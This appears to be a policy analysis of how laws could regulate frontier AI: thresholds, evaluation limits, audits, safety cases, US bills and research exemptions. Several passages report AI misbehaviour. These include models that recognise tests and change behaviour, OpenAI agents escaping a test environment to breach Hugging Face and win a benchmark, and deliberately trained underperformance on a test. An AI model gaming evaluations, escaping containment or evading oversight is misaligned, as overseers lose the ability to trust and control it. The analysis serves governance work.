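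These models also do better when they have more time to think, so a customer with a large budget can get more out of a model than its developer's tests revealed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing regimes and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches any duty to the compute spent when people use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the related case of dozens or hundreds of small models working on a problem in parallel. They see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model just because each small model was cheap to train.

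Developers can also get around a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. People usually count only the student's compute and leave out the teacher's. Distillation could help explain how firms with little compute stay close to the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's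 Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Since it depends on a stronger teacher, it mainly helps followers, so it is a bigger problem for a rule about dangerous capabilities than for one about the cutting edge.

Finally, a developer can start from someone else's model. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging an existing one. Anyone with modest hardware can use these methods on open-weight models. A law could add the original developer's compute to the modifier's total, but it would then apply to thousands of people who made trivial changes. If it ignored the original compute, it would miss someone who used very little compute to remove a powerful model's safeguards.

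### Measuring capability directly

A capability trigger would apply to o1-mini or a distilled model as readily as to a giant one. The AI Act already uses capability in principle, since training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, when the Commission designates a model itself, it uses criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data or the number of registered users. But the Commission has not made developing the capability test a priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission set aside the systemic-risk criteria for the year but kept the review of the compute threshold.

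If a rule covered models based on what they can do, its requirements for training would take effect late or not at all. A developer can estimate compute before a run, but has to train a model at least partly before anyone can measure its capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about which tendencies matter and what would count as evidence of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also favors compute, because tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of.

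A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or to look without much effort, because finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on the large companies for most of what it knows about their models. A regulator could run its own tests, but it would need access to the models and expert staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

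A relative test, such as being within a year of the best model, avoids some of this because people have to agree only on a ranking, not on what is dangerous. Outsiders already rank released models. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI's index gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. But such rankings leave out unreleased models, which are the ones a rule on development most needs to cover.

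### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI to finance, where the law regulates the bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if its own processes fail. The law can sensibly regulate each drug, by contrast, because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

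Their most persuasive argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures. It might also combine two models that are each fairly harmless alone, one a capable agent and the other a weak model that has extensive knowledge of biological weapons. A rule triggered by characteristics of the company can cover all of these risks, including those from internal use.

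An entity-based rule also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, a question already causing difficulty in Europe. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab had to consider whether OpenAI's Luna and Sol were separate models that each needed a public summary, and decided to treat such cases as separate in future. Under an entity-based rule, OpenAI could report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or deploying, and it would make no legal difference whether Luna and Sol were separate models.

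A developer could try to escape a rule based on spending by dividing the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for instance through banking law's tests of common control, and that it would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. Relabelling costs may be harder to detect, because developers often use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and someone has to decide how much of the cost belongs to each.

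Their threshold would also become outdated, though more slowly than one based on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Not all of that is research, but at such rates a $1 billion threshold no longer singles out the very largest developers. A government would have to raise it to keep the rule narrow.

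*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that generic developer-level thresholds seemed "generally undesirable". That judgement seems to apply better to tests such as headcount or total revenue than to spending on frontier research. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that catch up cheaply, which any spending threshold will miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Their proposal therefore suits a first step aimed at the cutting edge, but would be a poor choice for a government mainly worried about the spread of weapons knowledge.

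### Combining triggers and revising them

Because the three triggers have different weaknesses, most of these sources favour some combination of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use compute, if at all, as a simple initial filter to find developers that deserve closer attention, and *Beyond Training* calls it a useful pre-screen. Toner and Fist describe two ways to build on such a filter. The law could set a very high threshold and use other criteria to add particular models, or it could cover companies broadly and let them show that they should be exempt.

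The reach of the law depends heavily on whether it joins its tests with "and" or "or". California and New York use "and" for most of their duties, which therefore bind only developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its models for its own research would avoid most of SB 53, however capable those models were. If the law used "or" and replaced revenue with research spending, the laboratory would have to stay below every threshold to avoid these duties. The law would then cover more companies, including some that pose little risk, but this is tolerable if the duties at the entry level are light.

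Whatever tests the rule uses, someone must be able to change the thresholds. In California this takes an act of the legislature. In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (Article 51, ai-act-law.eu). It can do so without a new law, but it has been slow. In 2025, experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a mechanism for companies to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

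A legislature could reduce the need for such decisions by writing a relative threshold into the law, for example a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Epoch AI's central forecast implies that about 11 notable models a year would meet that threshold in 2030, while a total of 235 would by then have passed 10^26. Companies often keep the size of their training runs secret, so the law would have to make them report it to the regulator. As the largest run grew, older models would fall below the threshold even though they were no less dangerous than before. A government concerned about those models would still need the power to designate them by capability.

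## What should the rule require, and why is that hard to write down?

Governments can easily agree that nobody should be able to use a frontier AI model to kill people on a large scale, and that the people responsible for a model should stay in control of it. Turning those aims into a legal requirement is much harder. The law can require a bridge to carry a certain load because engineers agree on how to calculate and test the load, but no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the think tank Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on things "that do not yet exist", among them evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and a pool of certified assessors.

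A legislator can therefore require a result that nobody can verify, or require activities, such as testing and reporting, that may not produce that result. Most proposals combine the two.

### What a test can prove

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system during a test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have it too, because the evaluator may not have tried hard enough.

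Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who tries five times has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of seeing it succeed. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Better prompts, more tools and more time to reason can also raise the success rate. Two honest evaluators can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a law that only requires developers to test for an ability lets them choose how likely they are to find it.

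Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. If a safeguard holds in all n independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.1%. If users send a million such requests a day, up to 1,000 could get through. Attackers may do better, since they look for requests that work and repeat them.

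Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The international assessment of 2026 found that some models can tell the difference and change their behaviour. Running more trials does not solve this, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass three million trials as easily as 3,000. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but does not specify whether the evaluator, the developer or the model should be unaware of the test.

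A law can reasonably attach consequences to a bad test result, because a bad result is good evidence of danger. It then has to set a minimum effort for testing, or the developer that tests least carefully will be the most likely to avoid those consequences. It would be a mistake to treat a good result as proof of safety.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most ambitious attempt to define an acceptable outcome. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July with Democratic support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

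Applying this definition requires numbers that nobody has. If a model brought benefits worth $20 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would be acceptable as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe stayed below 2%. No existing method can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The definition would also allow a 1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which many voters would reject.

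### Principles or specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) treats drafting as a choice along a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would best serve the goal, but they cost more to enforce.

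Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from helping novices make biological weapons. It could write the requirement as a principle, such as "A developer must take reasonable steps to ensure that its models do not materially help a non-expert make a biological weapon." It could also write a specific rule, such as "A developer must test a model on the agency's 500 virology questions before release, and may not release it if it answers more than 100 correctly."

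Under the principle, one developer might hire biologists for three months of testing, while another might run an automated test over a weekend and call that reasonable. The regulator would have to persuade a court that the second developer had done too little, perhaps only after someone had been hurt. Neither developer would have known beforehand how much testing was enough.

The rule avoids that dispute but could easily miss the danger. A developer could train its model to get those 500 questions wrong and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Even if nobody cheated, the questions would measure only what a model knows, and a year later the more serious risk might be an agent that orders materials and corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes. That model would pass, and the developer could cite the result in its own defence.

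Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles, watch closely how developers comply, urgently build up the regulator's abilities, and make the rules more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new (which is less true than it was), and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

Their advice also has to be followed in full. Principles need a skilled regulator, which a government taking its first step is unlikely to have. If it adopts the principles but delays the supervision, the companies will decide for themselves what the principles mean. Twenty organisations warned the Senate against this in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

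Schuett and colleagues point out that the right level of detail can also vary by duty. Unlike a deadline for reporting an incident, a duty to prevent deception by a model cannot be exact from the first day.

### Duties to provide information

Disclosure is the least burdensome duty, because the large companies already publish most of the documents that a law would require. The law has to specify which facts a developer must publish, in how much detail, and what it may leave out. A regulator can easily check that a document exists, but would need access to the company to check that it is true. Disclosure becomes a formality when companies publish general statements that would fit any model. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Developers would still choose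 their own risk thresholds, as in California, unless the Under Secretary used these requirements to set a minimum standard for them.

What developers must report depends almost entirely on how the law defines an incident. California's law covers the theft of a model or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. It would probably have covered the break-in by OpenAI's agents that California's law missed. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer's lawyers could argue that a particular escape was only a malfunction.

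The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the opposite problem because it defines a loss-of-control scenario too broadly. The definition includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a customer-service program that answered in Spanish after its operator had told it to use English. This does little harm in a bill that uses the definition to decide what officials should study, but in a reporting law it would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

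The developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident, and has reasons to decide that it does not. American aviation regulators reduce a similar problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Neither the reporting nor the waiver is expensive if the definition of an incident is narrow enough to keep the number of reports manageable.

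Whistleblower protection also costs little, and it can reveal information that no report contains. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within a week, members of both parties had begun new efforts to regulate AI. The law has to specify whom it protects, what they may disclose and to whom, and how this fits with their duty to keep trade secrets. Courts usually judge whether an employer has retaliated.

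Whether a warning is protected can also depend on its content. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned partly because the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. That is a general concern about an industry, whereas California protects only disclosures about a specific and substantial danger. A company can also comply on paper by opening a reporting channel that its staff do not trust enough to use.

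### Duties to secure, audit and justify

A duty to protect model weights from theft has to specify the attacker. Keeping out an ordinary criminal is routine work for a large technology company, but stopping a foreign intelligence service that has recruited an employee is much more expensive, partly because fewer researchers can then work directly with the model. The FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework to cover the security of unreleased weights but doesn't specify an attacker, so unless the Under Secretary specifies one, companies could choose one that is easy to keep out. Inspectors can judge compliance with this duty better than with most, by examining the controls and hiring experts to try to break in, but the duty becomes a formality if they only check a list of controls.

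An independent audit can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and it can also judge whether that framework is good enough. Checking compliance requires access and patience, but judging the framework requires a standard of adequacy, which is hard to write down. The FRONTIER Act separates these tasks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. For those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verifier would also assess whether their precautions were adequate.

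Audits require scarce experts and can expose confidential information. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier House bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Audits can also become a formality, mainly because the company chooses and pays its auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave many of those securities undeserved top ratings. The FRONTIER Act bars the developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still hire the auditor.

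A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required one for offshore oil platforms. For a frontier model, the top claim might be that the model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards stop people from getting at it, and would have to give evidence for each step. The law would need to specify the claim, the level of confidence required, and what happens when circumstances change. A safety case suits frontier AI because developers can use whatever methods are best at the time, and because the burden of proof falls on them rather than on the regulator.

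A safety case would take months of expert work, however, and the regulator would need staff able to find the weak step in its argument. Otherwise it can be worse than nothing, because it gives false confidence. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork.

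In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a draft that could bring something like a safety case into American law. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Ya Libnan's report describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". If the law left the word undefined, developers would learn its meaning from the secretary's requests and later from the courts.

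### Access before release, licences and liability

Pre-release access lets the government examine a model before the public can use it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed this in a July bill, which PolicyRisk summarises in *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding identified several gaps in the bill. A developer could release the model after 21 days even if the NSA had not finished testing it, and there would be no procedure for settling a disagreement about the results.

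Under such a law, a developer complies by handing over the model and waiting. The government at least learns what is coming, which may greatly help the people who defend its computer networks. But the waiting period delays useful products, and each extra copy of the weights is another that spies could steal. Access tied to release also comes too late if the developer has already been using the model internally for months.

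Licensing would give officials a veto as well as access. A licensing law needs a standard that applicants must meet, an authority to apply it, a time limit and a right of appeal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no standard for applicants to meet, though it otherwise resembles a licensing law. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, anyone would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and supply whatever materials the department requested, including the weights. A developer whose model did badly could still release it. Licensing is the most burdensome of these duties if officials are slow, and it becomes a formality if they have to rely on tests that the applicant designed and ran.

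Liability, unlike the other duties, doesn't require anyone to define a safe model in advance. Injured people sue, and a court decides afterwards whether the developer should pay. The law still has to specify whether injured people must prove carelessness, and who pays when a criminal used the model. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

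The threat of lawsuits should work reasonably well for common harms, because a developer can estimate what it will have to pay and spend money on prevention, but it works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion harm than a $100 billion one. Compulsory insurance could help a little, but insurers have no record of past catastrophes to price from. They might simply accept a certificate as proof of care, and liability would then become a formality too.

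### The bills before Congress

| Proposal | Covers | Main requirement | Who would judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for richer developers | Safety framework, incident reports, audits | Commerce Department, auditors and licensed verifiers | Introduced July 2026 |
| "Duty of care" draft (Senate) | The most capable models | Reasonable steps against catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary; federal courts if the government blocks a release | Never published; talks stalled in September 2026 |
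| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Senate) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Take part in government testing | Energy Department | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| Warner's July bill (Senate) | Models that do well at tasks posing serious risks | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | NSA, using tests from a new risk board | Introduced July 2026 |

The most important difference between the Senate proposals is what happens after a model does badly in a test. Only the negotiated draft makes release depend on the result, unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power for the government to stop the release of models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge this in federal court. Senators had not settled how strong this power should be. Klobuchar insisted that developers would have to work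 with government experts to test their models.

The proposals also differ in what they cover. Warner's July bill (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition follows the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but a developer could not be sure whether the law applied until the board had published its tests.

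The fines are small compared with what the companies spend. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 a day, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so these fines would add about 0.1% and 1% to its computing costs. A court could impose larger fines, but a company that expected a large advantage from an early release might accept a fine. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on release matters more, if a court would order companies to comply with it.

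On 29 September 2026 Warner tried to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board and give the government access to models 45 days before release. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed their voluntary pledge the same day.

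The negotiated draft had also stalled by then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had ruled out committee action before the November election. Cruz expected any committee vote to come in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules because existing powers were enough.

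### Objections to binding requirements

Cruz has argued against even mild requirements. At an earlier hearing covered by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he warned that rules would saddle startups with compliance costs. He called official guidance documents "something out of Orwell" and said they were written as if engineers could not build AI responsibly without bureaucrats. The economic part of his argument is sound. A safety team that costs $20 million a year is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a small competitor, so imposing heavy requirements on every company would protect the largest ones.

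The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act would exempt any company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years from its framework and audit duties, which would remove most of the burden on startups. But the largest companies could still shape the standards to suit the methods they already use, and a new competitor would have to adopt those methods once it outgrew the exemption.

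Standards may also come too early. If a law names today's tests, companies will keep spending money to pass them even after researchers have found better ones. Legislators can reduce this danger by making the rules temporary. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the energy secretary would have to send Congress updated recommendations every year. The danger is greater when a federal law also overrides state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the override could take effect immediately while the new standards took years to develop, leaving a period with neither the state laws nor the federal standards in force. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal standards were ready.

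The regulator may not know enough to do its job. The EU's evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 staff, and *Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding. Supporters of that bill can answer that the Energy Department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have large computers and many scientists with security clearances. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models from several developers by agreement, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the center a permanent basis in law. Neither the department nor the center has a long record of judging whether a frontier model is safe, but nobody else outside the companies does either. Officials will develop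 some of this expertise only once a law gives them access.

The most serious objection to a power to block releases is that a government could use it to reward friends and punish critics. Recent events make this concern realistic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In early August the White House announced that it had finished its framework for voluntary reviews but did not disclose its contents (Fortune, 2026). The same week, five Democratic senators wrote a letter calling the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging models opaque (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

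These episodes happened without a law on frontier models, so refusing to pass one does not remove the risk. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, give reasons and defend their decisions in court. But court review would protect companies less than it seems to, because developers replace their models every few months and a company could win its case after the model had lost most of its value. Some of the evidence might also be classified, which would make it hard for the company to answer. A short deadline for the court and a judge with access to the classified evidence would help.

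### Who should write and update the standards

A government agency has the clearest authority to set standards, because it answers to elected officials and can compel companies to obey. Its main weakness is that it acts slowly. The FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to issue the first requirements, and the agency would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments for each regulation. An earlier Senate proposal from 2024, described by the Office of Sen. Hassan, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review the most advanced models before deployment, much as the government reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

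In a standards body, specialists, many of them from industry, agree on technical documents that a law can refer to. This works well for electrical plugs, where everyone gains from a common standard. In frontier AI, the developers employ most of the specialists and can afford to send them to meetings, so they would strongly influence rules meant to restrain them. Standards bodies also tend to wait for agreement, which is a serious drawback when experts still disagree about what to measure. The House draft that NetChoice criticised would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a similar role, developing guidelines and voluntary standards.

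The third possibility is to license private auditors and let them develop the methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and procedures for correcting problems. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In that case, the auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

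Private auditors can pay higher salaries than the government and change their methods without a new regulation. They could also try different approaches, which is useful while nobody knows which is best. But if developers can choose their auditor, the most lenient may get the most work. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but it may also lead auditors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in their reports. Auditors will also find it difficult to be independent, since most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

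The government would also still need expertise if it licensed auditors. The Under Secretary's staff would have to understand evaluations nearly as well as an auditor does to decide whether the auditor's plan is adequate. But they would have fewer decisions to make, because they would be judging a few auditors rather than every new model. Licensing auditors is more promising than leaving the methods entirely to an agency or a standards body, as long as the agency also tests some models itself and can compare its results with the auditors'.

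Whoever writes the standards needs the power to tighten them. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when setting the compute threshold, but only allows the threshold to be raised. As training becomes more efficient, equally capable models will fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose any new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

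## Can the law reach research, or only products?

Most rules now in force take effect when a developer releases a model or puts it to use. Legislators had good reasons for this. They wanted to protect science, and a product on sale is much easier to define than an experiment. But a developer can do harm with a model it never sells, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

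### The research exemptions

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Paragraph 6 excludes any system or model that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

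Nobody has settled whether these exemptions cover a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that they often do not. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a developer that gives its European staff access to a new system has put it into service and can no longer rely on paragraph 8. Paragraph 6 would still exempt the system, but only if the developer built it solely for science.

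The argument has two weak points. First, most frontier developers do their research outside Europe, so their own use may not be "in the Union". Second, the wording on own use applies to systems, while the Act's heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models. Recital 97 partly answers the second problem, although recitals guide courts without binding them. It exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

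European law applies more clearly to a model that the developer intends to sell than to one that will never leave the laboratory. Under the Code of Practice, Pistillo notes, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle and continue development only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

China's Interim Measures use a simpler test. Article 2 exempts developers that do not offer their service to the public in mainland China, and a scientific purpose makes no difference.

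California's SB 53 is the main exception to this pattern. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This duty is light, because officials don't get the assessment itself, the public cannot obtain the summary under the public records law, and the state cannot make a developer stop using a model internally. But the summaries give officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can examine.

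### Why release is a late place to start

A model can cause harm while it is still in internal use, a period that lasted six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal security test (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*). *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent escaped the test environment to get what it needed to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity quoted there, denied that it had "gone rogue" and said it had cheated to complete its task.

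That explanation is not very reassuring for a legislator, because it means an ordinary test can injure an outsider even when nobody acts maliciously and no customer is involved. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. If they are right, testing is itself hazardous, and a law that exempts testing does not cover that hazard. Laws against hacking still apply, but they do not require developers to take precautions.

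The other reason is that AI appears to be speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, and it may be smaller on work without clear answers.

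Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, but that the company's internal models rule this out. A regulator whose powers begin at release would therefore see the acceleration late. Even METR's readers see only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping its competitors.

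### Four things a rule could restrict

"AI research" is too broad a term for a statute. A legislature could restrict large experiments, the use of AI to automate AI research, work on new training methods, or publication, and each needs its own definition.

**Large experiments.** A rule could apply to any experiment that uses more than a stated number of operations to train a general-purpose model. This is the easiest definition to write because it extends existing compute thresholds. But many important ideas begin in small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed perform that many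 operations in about three days.

A threshold of 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of California's, would cover university groups and start-ups, along with a good deal of harmless work on translation or speech. A threshold of 10^24 would spare nearly all of them but miss most new ideas when they are first tested. It would still matter, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and developers need large runs to find out which. The main legitimate work it would catch is safety research on large models, such as training one to deceive in order to test a deception detector. The rule would also have to count related runs together, or a developer could avoid it by splitting 10^24 FLOP into a thousand experiments of 10^21.

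Politicians have recently focused on automated AI research. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill in December 2026 that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement.

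A law restricting recursive self-improvement would have to define it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would count if a coding agent improved a training pipeline, or if it ran the experiments and picked the best results. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, define recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor "without human involvement". A company could easily avoid that legal test by having an employee approve each change without reading it. A broad definition would cover too much. Ginns and colleagues report that Claude models write more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase and lead 26% of its AI research and development, so a ban on any use of AI in developing AI would stop most of the company's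 work, including bug fixes and automated safety tests.

A cap on the share of computing power avoids an outright ban, but officials would still have to decide which computation counts as automated research. A developer allowed to use 10% of its chips for this research could also do three times as much of it if it tripled its stock of chips. California's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter and could correct for this growth if it had good figures.

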